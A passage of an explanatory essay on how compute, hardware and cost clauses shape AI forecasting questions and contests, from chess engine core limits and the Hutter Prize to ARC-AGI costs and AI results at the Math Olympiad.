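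On compute, he wrote that he and Besiroglu would "easily" lose the prediction if the trend continued for another three and a half years. This seems too harsh. Seven doublings from PaLM would multiply its cost by 128, to between $1.2 billion and $2.2 billion at 2022 prices. But compute was getting cheaper, and if prices fell 30% a year, the same run would cost $330 million to $620 million at the end of the period. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* similarly projected a cost of $380 million for the most expensive run of 2025, with a 90% interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion. A $1 billion run by 2026 was possible, but not the most likely outcome on the evidence from 2022.

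Another person offered to take the 2030 version of the bet if a deliberate or coordinated slowdown by the major labs would void it. A commenter asked whether OpenAI's months of testing before it released GPT-4 would count as a slowdown, and the proposer wasn't sure. Such an exception needs its own definition, such as a public agreement among named companies to limit training runs.

### A computer of any size

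Some bets about AI deliberately set no compute limit. For example, in 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, human judges exchange text messages with people and a machine, and the machine passes if the judges can't reliably tell which one it is. The bet was the first on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's site for long-term wagers, and its $20,000 stakes go to charity.

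The rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) define a computer as any nonbiological intelligence, whatever technology it uses. The computer may simulate neurons but may not include a human being or biological neurons. The definition depends on what the machine is made of, so it excludes a laptop connected to a few living brain cells but counts a data centre with a million chips as one computer.

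In the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, three judges each interview the computer for two hours, a total of six hours per trial. The rules set no limit on chips, cost or electricity during those hours. This suits their disagreement, which is about whether a machine can pass at all. A bet about cheap or widely available AI would need a different definition, such as one based on home hardware.

The rules do leave one way to set a hardware limit. A committee of three, normally including both bettors or people they choose, writes the detailed procedure for each test, including "specifications of the equipment to be used". Its main task is to prevent cheating, so it could reasonably require a connection that keeps human helpers from answering for the machine. A rule that the computer must fit on a desk would be much harder to justify, because it would contradict the general definition. Kurzweil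 and Kapor can agree to change a general rule, but only if it is inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent.

Disputes about this bet have so far concerned the conversation rather than the machine. In 2014, supporters of the chatbot Eugene Goostman claimed it had passed a Turing test. Kurzweil, who stood to gain from such a claim, rejected it and published a transcript to show the program's weaknesses, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected many more dubious claims before a machine really passed. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus later put the chance of a pass before 2030 at 85% in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020).

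### Units in questions about the largest run

Forecasting sites often ask how large the biggest training run will be by a certain date. The site pays or scores forecasters according to the published result, so an ambiguous unit or a missing source affects everyone who took part.

Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) used a unit that was common in AI research at the time. A petaFLOPS-day is the work that a machine does in one day at a speed of 10^15 operations a second:

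10^15 × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

A petaFLOPS-day measures total operations, although petaFLOPS is a speed. An easy mistake is to multiply the chips' peak speed by the number of days, which overstates the compute by a factor of 2.5 if utilisation is 40%. The question has resolved for two dates, at 31,700 and 321,000 petaFLOPS-days, or about 2.7 × 10^24 and 2.8 × 10^25 operations. The median forecast that Metaculus recorded for the larger result was about 17,000 petaFLOPS-days, which was too low by a factor of about 19, so a conversion mistake of 2.5 times would have been small by comparison.

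A later version, Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used in large* (2022), asks for the highest *estimated* total in FLOP, so an estimate can settle the question without proof of the true total. It remains open for forecasts until 2123, and no research group can promise to keep publishing estimates that long.

A third group of Metaculus questions is about money. The first year of *What will the most expensive AI training run be* resolved at $178 million, while the median forecast was about $128 million. The question avoids a dispute over what counts as an operation, but whoever resolves it needs a price for the compute, which raises the same problems as the 2022 bet.

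Question writers sometimes explain the unit incorrectly. The title of Manifold's *Will the largest machine learning training run (in FLOP)* refers to a total, but the background text defines FLOPs as operations per second. The criteria use the total again, so a sensible judge would ignore the mistake. It would matter more in a question about a fixed threshold such as 10^26, since no cluster comes close to 10^26 operations per second.

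### Sources and deadlines

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting site run by the research organisation RAND, opened a more detailed question in September 2025. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) concerns a threshold of 10^27 operations and a deadline of June 1, 2027. It asks separately about American and other developers. Three questions with different sources show how much the rest of the wording matters:

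| Question | Whose figure counts | What has to happen in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | The developer's, otherwise Epoch AI's | The developer publishes the model by May 31, 2027 |
| 10^26 FLOP in China (Manifold) | A credible media report with a valid calculation | The report appears before January 1, 2027 |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP (Manifold) | Epoch AI's | Epoch AI makes the estimate in 2026 |

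Suppose a Chinese company finishes a training run of 2 × 10^27 operations in Malaysia in November 2026 and publishes the model in December, and Epoch AI estimates its compute in February 2027. RAND's question resolves "Yes" for non-American developers, because the model was published in time and the criterion is the company's country. The Manifold question about China doesn't count the run, because it took place outside China. The question also requires a report before the end of 2026, so a run in Shanghai with the same dates wouldn't count either.

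The title of RAND's question is about whether someone will *train* a model before the deadline, but its criteria depend on when the model appears. A company could finish training in March 2027, test the model for three months and publish it in June, too late to count. The publication date is easier to verify, since outsiders rarely know when training ended, but forecasters have to allow for the delay between the two.

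The third question is about Epoch AI's estimate itself, so it can resolve correctly even if the estimate is wrong. RAND does nearly the same when a developer gives no figure. Its administrators ignore the confidence labels that Epoch AI attaches to its estimates, so a "speculative" estimate of 1.1 × 10^27 counts as a "Yes", even though its stated margin runs from about 3.5 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^28. Relying on the estimate gives a clear answer, but one less closely tied to the compute actually used.

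Under RAND's terms, a developer's own statement overrides Epoch AI's estimate, even though the developer may count differently. The terms don't specify whether to include synthetic data or failed attempts in reinforcement learning. If a company announces 9 × 10^26 operations under a narrow count and Epoch AI estimates 1.2 × 10^27 under a broader one, the company's figure is used and the question remains unresolved.

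### When nobody publishes a figure

If a developer releases a model without giving its training compute, RAND's administrators wait for Epoch AI to estimate it. If Epoch AI has stopped making estimates, they consult experts or other research organisations. The terms don't cover the more likely case in which Epoch AI still makes estimates but has too little information about a particular model. They also set no deadline for the estimate.

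Someone forecasting RAND's question has to predict disclosure as well as training. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes a database of more than 3,700 models, but Epoch AI bases its counts above compute thresholds only on publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. Missing disclosures may already be affecting those counts. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the compute used in the largest run would double in about five months, so a successor to Grok 4 should have passed 10^27 operations around the end of 2025. Yet Grok 4 was still the largest known run in July 2026. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have trained larger models without publishing enough for an estimate.

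Another Manifold question is about the training compute of the first model to reach one of Anthropic's safety levels. It resolves on the first credible report of that compute. If people reasonably disagree about whether a report is credible, the question's author can hold a one-week poll to decide. For disputes about the calculation, the author follows Epoch AI's method as closely as is practical. A poll guarantees an answer, but the voters may have money or points at stake in the result.

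Under RAND's terms, the administrators also void the question if new information shows that a model published before the question opened had already used 10^27 operations. That is fair when the event had happened before anyone made a forecast. But if Epoch AI doubled its estimate for Grok 4 in 2027, the administrators would have to void the question even if two newer models had clearly passed the threshold. A revision of that size would be within the margin that Epoch AI allows for its most confident estimates. The terms could instead have counted only models published after the question opened.

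A question can also lose the source needed to resolve it. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would determine before 2026 that a model had used at least 10^26 operations. Forecasters put the chance at 90%. Metaculus annulled the question on January 20, 2025, probably because President Trump revoked the executive order that had required developers to report such models that same day. The following month, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations.

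## What makes a hardware limit fair in a contest?

A badly written compute condition can leave forecasters unable to settle their question, and in a contest it can also change who wins. Organisers have tried three kinds of rule. Some organisers let entrants bring any machine, though some entrants can afford better ones than others. Others run every program on the same machine, so that only the software differs. A few set a budget of money or electrical power and let entrants choose their own hardware within it. Chess programmers have argued about these rules for decades.

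### The eight-core world championship

The International Computer Games Association (ICGA) organised the World Computer Chess Championship, a contest between chess programs. From 2002 the ICGA held a single championship open to any machine. In December 2008 its president, David Levy, announced that entrants in 2009 could use at most eight processor cores. A core is the part of a processor that carries out instructions, and a chess program can split its search for a good move across several cores. The leading program, Rybka, had been using 40 cores.

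In *Times They Are A Changing*, Levy wrote that the ICGA saw no point in a title that a team could win through processing power alone. He chose a limit of eight cores because ordinary shops sold eight-core machines, and promised to review the number every year. He had always opposed handicapping programs according to their hardware, because he didn't think anyone could do it fairly. He exempted Go and several other games from the limit. The aim in chess was now to find the best program, since programs had already beaten the best human players. That hadn't yet happened in Go, where the ICGA wanted the fastest possible progress.

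The ICGA then had to define a core. A month before the event, *Clarification of the 8-cores rule for the WCCC (updated)* (Levy, 2009) limited entrants to eight "logical cores" on one motherboard. Logical cores are those the operating system detects, and a feature called hyperthreading makes one physical core appear as two. Rybka's team said in *The Rybka Report* (Chess Daily News) that the ICGA later allowed hyperthreading and small clusters with eight cores in total. By then Lukas Cimiotti, who built the team's hardware, had bought an expensive Intel workstation processor. If he had known, he would have linked two four-core machines instead.

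Many programmers objected to the limit itself. In the forum debate *WCCC 2009*, Robert Hyatt, who co-wrote the former champion Cray Blitz and posted as bob, argued that competition on unequal hardware had driven the field forward and that equal machines would have set it back by at least ten years. Richard Pijl, who wrote the program The Baron, pointed out that using more than two cores well is difficult, so the main investment is in the software. This is a good argument against assuming that a large machine guarantees a win, but a programmer whose software can use many cores well still needs a machine that has them. Another participant asked who would provide every programmer with 40 cores, and compared the limit to the rules that stop rich Formula 1 teams from outspending the others.

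In ChessBase's *Rybka wins 17th World Computer Chess Championship* (2009), Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the chess program Rybka, objected to the eight-core limit. Loose limits encourage innovation and strict ones make a contest cheaper to enter, but he thought eight cores did neither. The limit ruled out clusters of ordinary parts and rewarded expensive workstations.

The results support him on the second point. Four of the top five programs ran on the same Intel Xeon W5580 processors, according to ICGA's *17th World Computer Chess Championship*, and the fifth switched to eight Intel cores for the last two rounds. In another thread, *WCCC 2009*, Diep's programmer estimated that such a system cost €10,000. He could have built a 16-core machine from second-hand AMD parts for about $2,500, but the limit excluded it. By his count, the AMD machine had a combined clock speed of 35.2 gigahertz, compared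 with 28.8 for the Intel one. Adding up clock speeds is crude, because chips differ in how much they do per cycle and a chess search never divides perfectly among cores. Still, the limit clearly favoured a few fast cores over many slow ones, and fast cores cost more.

Rybka won the championship on eight cores with 8 points out of 9, and won an event without a hardware limit on a 52-core cluster. Hardware still made a large difference to its strength. In a test match, Rybka on the cluster beat Rybka on a single four-core processor by 37 wins to 2, with 25 draws, a lead of 213 points on Elo, the usual rating scale in chess. A lead that large could easily outweigh the difference between two similar programs.

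In 2011 the ICGA disqualified Rybka, accusing its author, Vasik Rajlich, of copying from two other programs. Junior, Shredder and Deep Sjeng became joint champions for 2009. The rule on original code therefore changed the official result, while Rybka had finished first with and without the core limit.

### Two titles instead of one

After the 2009 event, the ICGA surveyed the programmers and dropped its hardware limit. ICGA's *Rules for the 18th World Computer-Chess Championship* (2010) allowed any hardware in that championship and added a second contest, the World Chess Software Championship. The host lent the computers for the second contest, and the two machines in each game had to match as closely as possible in cores, speed and memory. Teams could enter both contests for one fee. Schaeffer (2023) announced both championships for that year. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *World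 Computer Chess Championship*, the ICGA planned the 2024 editions as the last.

Having separate open and software titles was a better solution than limiting cores. The open title rewarded the strongest combination of program and machine, while the software title rewarded the best program on ordinary hardware. Nobody had to define a core, and buying a faster processor gave no advantage in the contest for the software title.

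Requiring identical machines still gives an advantage to programs designed for that type of machine. Hyatt gave examples from the same-machine tournaments that Don Beal, a computer scientist in London, once organised. Cray Blitz depended on special features of Cray supercomputers and ran far more slowly on a PC. Deep Thought, a forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue, used purpose-built chips and couldn't take part at all. Hyatt blamed these exclusions for the lack of interest that ended the tournaments.

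A hardware limit that puts a program at a disadvantage doesn't always decide the result. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero uses a neural network and normally runs on graphics chips. In the 2022 software championship it had to run on a laptop processor, and it still came third with 6.5 points out of 10, half a point short of a tie for first, according to the project's website.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

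The 2017 match between AlphaZero and Stockfish showed how hard it is to compare different kinds of chip. AlphaZero, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, had learned chess by playing against itself. Stockfish was a leading conventional chess program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reported that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games, drew 72 and lost none.

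AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and Stockfish used 64 processor threads. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, but AlphaZero ran each one through a large neural network. Because the programs did such different work on each position, their speeds don't show which had the better hardware.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to other conditions of the match. In comments published by Lichess, he complained that the Stockfish version was a year old, that the fixed time per move weakened it, and that one gigabyte was far too little for its hash table, which stores positions the program has already examined. He called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans", but accepted that more work could have made AlphaZero stronger as well.

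DeepMind later published a longer match that addressed some of these complaints. Its settings appear to be those given in *Learning to Play* (2026), where Stockfish had 44 processor cores and a 32-gigabyte hash table, and each player had three hours plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost six. Its lead fell from about 100 Elo points to about 50, so the original conditions may have exaggerated its advantage but did not account for all of it. AlphaZero still had its four TPUs, in a machine that also had 44 ordinary cores.

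The match conditions also did not account for training. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games and 64 newer ones to adjust the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, which took about 20,000 TPU-hours for the practice games alone. Limiting both sides to the same hardware during play would not have changed the amount of compute used in training.

### Operations, power or price

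In *AlphaGo and Stockfish played on similar hardware*, a forum thread about the match, chess programmers proposed several ways to compare the TPUs with the ordinary processor that ran Stockfish. Floating-point speed makes the TPUs look much more powerful. One of the programmers, H. G. Muller, objected that this measures what neural networks need. He said the ordinary processor would look "infinitely more powerful" if they compared the speed of the compare-and-branch instructions Stockfish relies on. He preferred to compare the number of transistors, chip area or power consumption, and judged the TPUs to be the smaller devices on those measures.

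One participant, Milos, preferred a limit based on price, since most people couldn't buy a TPU. Using the prices of comparable graphics cards, he first estimated that an AlphaZero machine would cost about $9,000, and later that the four TPUs alone would cost $24,000, though he assumed the same equivalence between TPUs and graphics cards both times. Muller replied that a chip doesn't become less powerful when it goes on sale cheaply. That is true, but price still matters if the aim is to give poorer entrants a chance.

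Testers of Leela also tried a conversion formula. Dietrich Kappe, who devised the "Leela ratio", set it to 1 when the two programs examined positions in the same proportion as in the 2017 match:

Leela ratio = 875 × (Leela's positions per second ÷ Stockfish's positions per second)

If Leela examines 40,000 positions a second and Stockfish 100 million, the ratio is 0.35, which suggests that Leela has too little hardware. But a smaller network also raises Leela's speed, so a change in software can look like a change in hardware. The formula also treats the disputed match as the standard of balance. Kappe meant the formula to counter tests in which Leela had a good graphics card and Stockfish a single processor core. In the thread *Usefulness of "Leela ratio"* (corres, 2019), Kappe called his own formula naive and outdated.

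The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online tournament, doesn't try to make the hardware equal. It gives conventional programs a large processor machine and neural-network programs a set of graphics cards. In older rules on the site of TCEC, the division was 43 processor cores against two cards. By early 2026 it was 512 processor threads against eight RTX 5090s, with 32 additional processor cores to support the cards. Schröder (2026), in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, asked whether this was fair, since Stockfish had beaten Leela in six finals in a row. The replies included these comparisons:

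| Measure | Processors for Stockfish | Graphics cards for Leela | Leela's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads or cores | 512 | 174,080 | 340 times |
| Rated power | 720 watts | 4,600 watts | 6.4 times |
| Approximate price | $5,000–10,000, refurbished | $20,000 | 2–4 times |

A graphics core is much simpler than a processor core, so the first row is a weak comparison. But all three measures favour Leela, and Stockfish won anyway, so better hardware probably doesn't explain Stockfish's victories. The 2017 match is harder to judge because floating-point speed and price favoured AlphaZero, while Muller's measures did not.

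Unequal hardware can still be useful for comparing results over time if it stays the same. Andrew Grant, another chess programmer, noted that Chess.com had used the same two server processors and two A100 graphics chips in its tournaments for years. Leela had fallen from contending for first place to fifth in the rapid events, and because the hardware had not changed, he could attribute the fall to changes in software.

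### A budget instead of a machine

The 2026 rules of the Single Board Computer Competition (SBCC), a student contest, allowed clusters costing up to $6,000 and drawing up to 250 watts. The power limit is less than half the rated power of a single RTX 5090. Teams could spend the budget on many slow chips or fewer fast ones, so choosing the hardware well was part of the contest.

The rules use American list prices, so a team gains nothing from a discount. The second-hand AMD machine that the 2009 chess limit excluded would not have benefited from its low price under these rules either. The organisers also barred Apple's M1 to M5 chips and required at least four processor sockets of the same type, apparently because a budget alone didn't produce the kind of contest they wanted.

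In the chess debate, one programmer proposed a limit on total energy per game, measured in joules. A limit in watts is easier to enforce with a meter, but a joule limit would let a program save energy on easy moves and use it on hard ones.

### The Hutter Prize

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter has run a text compression contest since 2006. Entrants must compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia text without losing any characters, and the score is the combined size of the compressed file and the programs. Hutter believes that good compression requires good prediction, and therefore a form of intelligence. An entry that beats the record by 1% earns 1% of a nominal €500,000.

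The current rules of the Hutter Prize allow each program 10 gigabytes of working memory, 100 gigabytes of disk space and no graphics chip. The time limit depends on the machine:

maximum time in hours = 70,000 ÷ T

T is the machine's score on Geekbench 5, a standard speed test. The time limit is inversely proportional to T, so an entrant with a slower computer gets more time. One of Hutter's two test machines scores 1,427 on a single core, which allows about 49 hours, and the other scores 1,310, which allows about 53. The adjustment is approximate because Geekbench averages many kinds of task, and a compressor may depend more on memory speed.

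The rules also list T for all cores together. With four cores, the first machine scores 4,667 and the limit falls to 15 hours. But the organiser's FAQ, Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, describes a restriction to one core, and the rule would be clearer if it included this restriction. The FAQ also still gives an older limit of 100 hours.

Hutter's main reason for the memory limit is cost. If 5,000 of 10,000 potential entrants each had to spend €100 on more memory, they would together spend as much as the whole nominal prize. The first winner had no suitable computer and cycled eight kilometres to test his program at a friend's home. Hutter also wants to reward better algorithms rather than larger budgets. He excludes graphics chips because they favour methods that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, and he doesn't want to discourage other ideas.

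He considered a penalty for slow programs instead of a fixed time limit. A theoretical rule would add one bit to the score each time the running time doubles. Under that rule, a program that takes 30 days would score only about 21 bits worse than one that takes a second. That is less than three bytes, which is too little to matter in a file of more than 100 million bytes.

Unlike the conditions of the AlphaZero match, these rules also limit the work done before the final test. The compressor that produces the file must meet the same time and memory limits, and its size counts towards the score. An entrant therefore can't train a huge neural network elsewhere and include its parameters without their size counting too. An entrant can use a network only if it learns from the text while compressing it.

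Most recent winners have come close to the limits. The 2024 record, by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll, used 95% of the permitted memory and 99% of the time, according to Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. The limits have also excluded methods that were efficient in other ways. In 2006 Dmitry Shkarin's program beat the starting record by 1.5% and took 30 minutes instead of five hours, but it did not qualify because it used 1,650 megabytes of memory.

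A larger exclusion concerns neural networks. In January 2021 a program built on a transformer network beat the best compressor without a time limit by more than 3%. It was too slow for the prize, which has since gone to improvements of 1% to 1.6%. This is a serious drawback for a contest meant to encourage progress towards general AI, because the most successful language models have come from methods that need a lot of computing. The prize is better evidence of what a clever programmer can do with an ordinary PC than of progress towards general AI.

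Contest rules that specify a fixed machine still need practical details. James Bowery, who advises entrants on the contest's mailing list, found that every winning program since 2021 crashed on his AMD computer because of a compiler fault. In *Guidance for new contestants* (2024), he recommended measuring the Geekbench score on a rented Google cloud machine so that anyone can repeat the result on the same configuration.

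### Contests on the organiser's machines

In many machine-learning contests, the organisers run the entrants' code. In the 2024 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition, Meta and Amazon each set a challenge for language models and ran the submissions on machines with four NVIDIA T4 chips. Meta's challenge, on factual questions, allowed 30 seconds per answer. Entries to the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, also run on fixed hardware.

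Four T4s have 64 gigabytes of memory between them, so a model with 70 billion parameters fits only after compression. Together the chips can perform at most about 260 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 7.8 × 10^15 per answer, though a real system performs far fewer.

The contest was fair in that every system had the same resources when it answered, but it didn't give teams equal resources for building their systems. Teams that had experience with the T4 also had an advantage, because the chip is an old design that cannot run some of the fast software written for newer chips.

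### Access, efficiency and scale

There is little evidence that hardware limits bring in entrants with less money. The clearest case is a Hutter Prize winner who didn't own a suitable computer. The 2009 chess championship, which limited hardware, attracted ten programs, while the unlimited event attracted only six, but the Rybka team attributed the difference to the prestige of the world title.

A limit on the test machine also leaves a large advantage to entrants who can run more experiments before they submit. A Hutter Prize entrant with one PC can complete about 175 full runs a year at 50 hours each. A company with 1,000 PCs can complete 175,000 and keep the best settings, and its winning program will still satisfy every limit. None of these contests restricts such experiments, and an organiser would find it very hard to check compliance with a rule that did. Short tests on smaller files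 help the entrant with one PC, but they don't eliminate the company's advantage.

Limits reward efficiency, but only on the chosen hardware. A program that gets the most from one processor core may gain nothing from a thousand, and so lose there to a method that looked useless on one. Whether that is unfair depends on what the organiser wants to find out, so Levy's decision to exempt Go was sensible. An eight-core limit would have excluded Deep Blue, which used hundreds of purpose-built chips when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and became the first computer to defeat a reigning world chess champion in a match.

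## What happens when a result uses more compute than the rules allow?

A contest organiser can disqualify a program that exceeds the hardware limit, but forecasters have no control over how much compute an AI company uses on a test. If a company announces a high enough score but exceeded the compute limit to get it, the compute clause determines whether the question resolves "Yes" or "No".

### o3 and the $10,000 cap

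ARC-AGI-1, published by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a test of abstract reasoning. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In 2024, a program had to be open source, run on the contest's hardware and score 85% to win the foundation's main cash prize. The foundation's public leaderboard also accepted commercial models if a run cost less than $10,000.

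OpenAI's o3 took the test in December 2024 in two configurations. One generated six samples, or candidate solutions, per puzzle and the other generated 1,024, which took about 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the scores. The costs below assume $80 per million tokens:

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total cost | Cost per puzzle |
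|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unpublished | 6 | 75.7% | $2,680 | $27 |
| 100 unpublished | 1,024 | 87.5% | $456,000 | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | $8,880 | $22 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | $760,000 | $1,900 |

The 75.7% score qualified for first place on the leaderboard, but the 87.5% score didn't because its run cost 46 times the cap. Neither score could win the cash prize, since o3 wasn't open source. Even the cheaper configuration used far more compute than prize entrants had. The 2025 contest, which used the harder ARC-AGI-2, allowed about $0.42 of compute per puzzle, according to a Manifold question about the prize.

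Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* asked when an AI system would score 85% on the 400 public puzzles, with spending "roughly in line with" the leaderboard's limit. Eleven days before the end of 2024, o3 scored 91.5%, but it spent 76 times the limit. Within the limit, it fell about nine puzzles short of 85%. The question resolved "No" for 2024 but would have resolved "Yes" without the compute clause, and one trader regretted betting before reading the full rules.

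### One run at three prices

o3 had no public price when it took the test, so ARC Prize used the prices of other OpenAI models. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the first published cost of the cheaper public run as $6,677, or about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times higher, and in December 2025 to that of o3-pro. Multiplying each price by the number of tokens in the six-sample runs gives:

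| Price per million tokens | 100 unpublished puzzles | 400 public puzzles | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 (December 2024) | $2,010 | $6,660 | $8,670 |
| $600 (March 2025) | $20,100 | $66,600 | $86,700 |
| $80 (December 2025) | $2,680 | $8,880 | $11,560 |

At the March 2025 price, the first-place run was over the cap. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* put the run's cost at about $200 per puzzle. At the latest price, the run is under the cap again, unless the cap applies to both sets together. The Manifold question's author had admitted that it was unclear how to treat a private model with no known price. If o3 had solved nine more public puzzles in the cheaper configuration, the answer would have depended on whose price the author used.

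The model's name would also have been a poor basis for a bet, because OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize measured that version at 41% on the low setting and 53% on the medium setting.

Commercial models also caused confusion over Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*. The question depended on the score of the entry that won the contest's top-score prize, so a commercial model's high score outside the contest couldn't affect it. It resolved "No" on December 5. One trader asked whether there was any chance of reopening it for GPT-5.2, a new OpenAI model, and another asked separately what commercial models had to do with the question.

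### Three days for an Olympiad problem

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) get three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved four of that year's six problems, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. According to a DeepMind statement quoted in the forum discussion *AI achieves silver medal standard*, one of the four took only minutes, but the systems needed as long as three days for the rest. With one more point, a bet on a gold-medal score would have resolved "Yes", but it would have resolved "No" if it had also required the systems to finish within contest time.

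As with training runs, a time limit alone would not have capped DeepMind's compute. If the search could be split perfectly across machines, 16 times as many machines could have done three days of work in one contest session.

A year later, Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of six problems, just enough for gold, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). OpenAI said it had followed the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access (*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*). *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) notes that Google worked with the IMO, while outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for many details.

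### The Yudkowsky–Christiano bet

These results settled a bet between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Christiano published their predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the Olympiads through 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They staked reputation instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability. If none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability of that outcome was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

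The post's conditions referred to the "time controls etc." of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI systems. The contest also required entrants to publish their software before the Olympiad began. Yudkowsky objected that such a requirement could make a prediction false even if the technical capability existed, and he bet on the capability.

Christiano later wrote much more detailed terms, which appear in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. They set no limit on chips, operations or money. A company could use any cluster that physically existed before the Olympiad, but had to choose its software and settings in advance and finish each day's problems within four and a half hours.

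The terms also barred a company from making a hundred attempts of four and a half hours each and reporting only the one that won gold. It could divide its cluster among a hundred approaches that each used 1% of the compute, or let an automated rule choose the most promising one. This effectively limited each company to what its own cluster could do in the time allowed. But if a hundred companies each made an attempt, one success would be enough, even if it came by luck.

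Christiano also planned for missing information. If a company gave no running time and its system seemed to benefit from very large amounts of compute, he would first ask the company, and then assume that the system had exceeded the limit. If the company gave times only for the problems the system solved, he would assume that the system had divided its time equally among the problems it was still working on. For example, suppose a system solves one problem almost instantly, solves another after two hours, and never solves the third. Dividing the time equally gives the last two problems two and a quarter hours each, so the two-hour solution counts, but a three-hour solution wouldn't.

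The market resolved "Yes" and Christiano confirmed the result, according to a comment on his original post. He didn't need to know how much compute either company had used.

### Gold in one market and not in another

Other markets on the same Olympiad had different conditions. Before the contest, a commenter on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noted that the odds in that market were about 70%, compared with 30% on real-money sites. Another commenter said the real-money questions probably required an open-source AI.

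One of them was on Polymarket, where traders exchanged about $1 million. Struct's copy of the question, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, gives the condition as "any AI gets a gold medal". But the resolution sources are the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, a separate contest for publicly shared models that the trading firm XTX Markets funds. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* also relied on the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets.

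| Question | Main condition | Effect of the 2025 results |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky–Christiano (Manifold) | Built before the contest and within contest time | Resolved "Yes" |
| Publicly accessible AI (Manifold) | Available to the public before the contest | Apparently resolved "No" |
| Polymarket's question (Struct) | Winner of the Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize | "Yes" at 0.1 cents on the dollar in the last recorded trades |

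The second question in the table is Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*. Google and OpenAI had used experimental models that the public couldn't yet try, and no public model came close to gold in an independent test.

### 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

A result can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model can retain. ARC Prize uses two harnesses to test models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions released in March 2026. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features the model's developer designed, such as saving the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressing long conversations.

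ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these results for OpenAI's model at three of six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Here the runs with higher scores cost less. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, probably because it could reuse earlier reasoning instead of repeating it. A cap of $25,000 would have allowed all six Provider Adapter runs and none of the Standard ones. Anyone writing a question about only the Standard harness would therefore need to specify that harness, since no spending cap could allow the Standard runs and exclude the cheaper Provider Adapter ones.

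A question about reaching 80% would resolve "Yes" with one harness and "No" with the other. With Astra's best result, a question about reaching 50% would resolve the same way with either harness. Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* had nevertheless considered excluding harnesses that third parties build around existing models.

The choice also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by turning on saved reasoning and compression. Many news reports later compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison, and gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair one.

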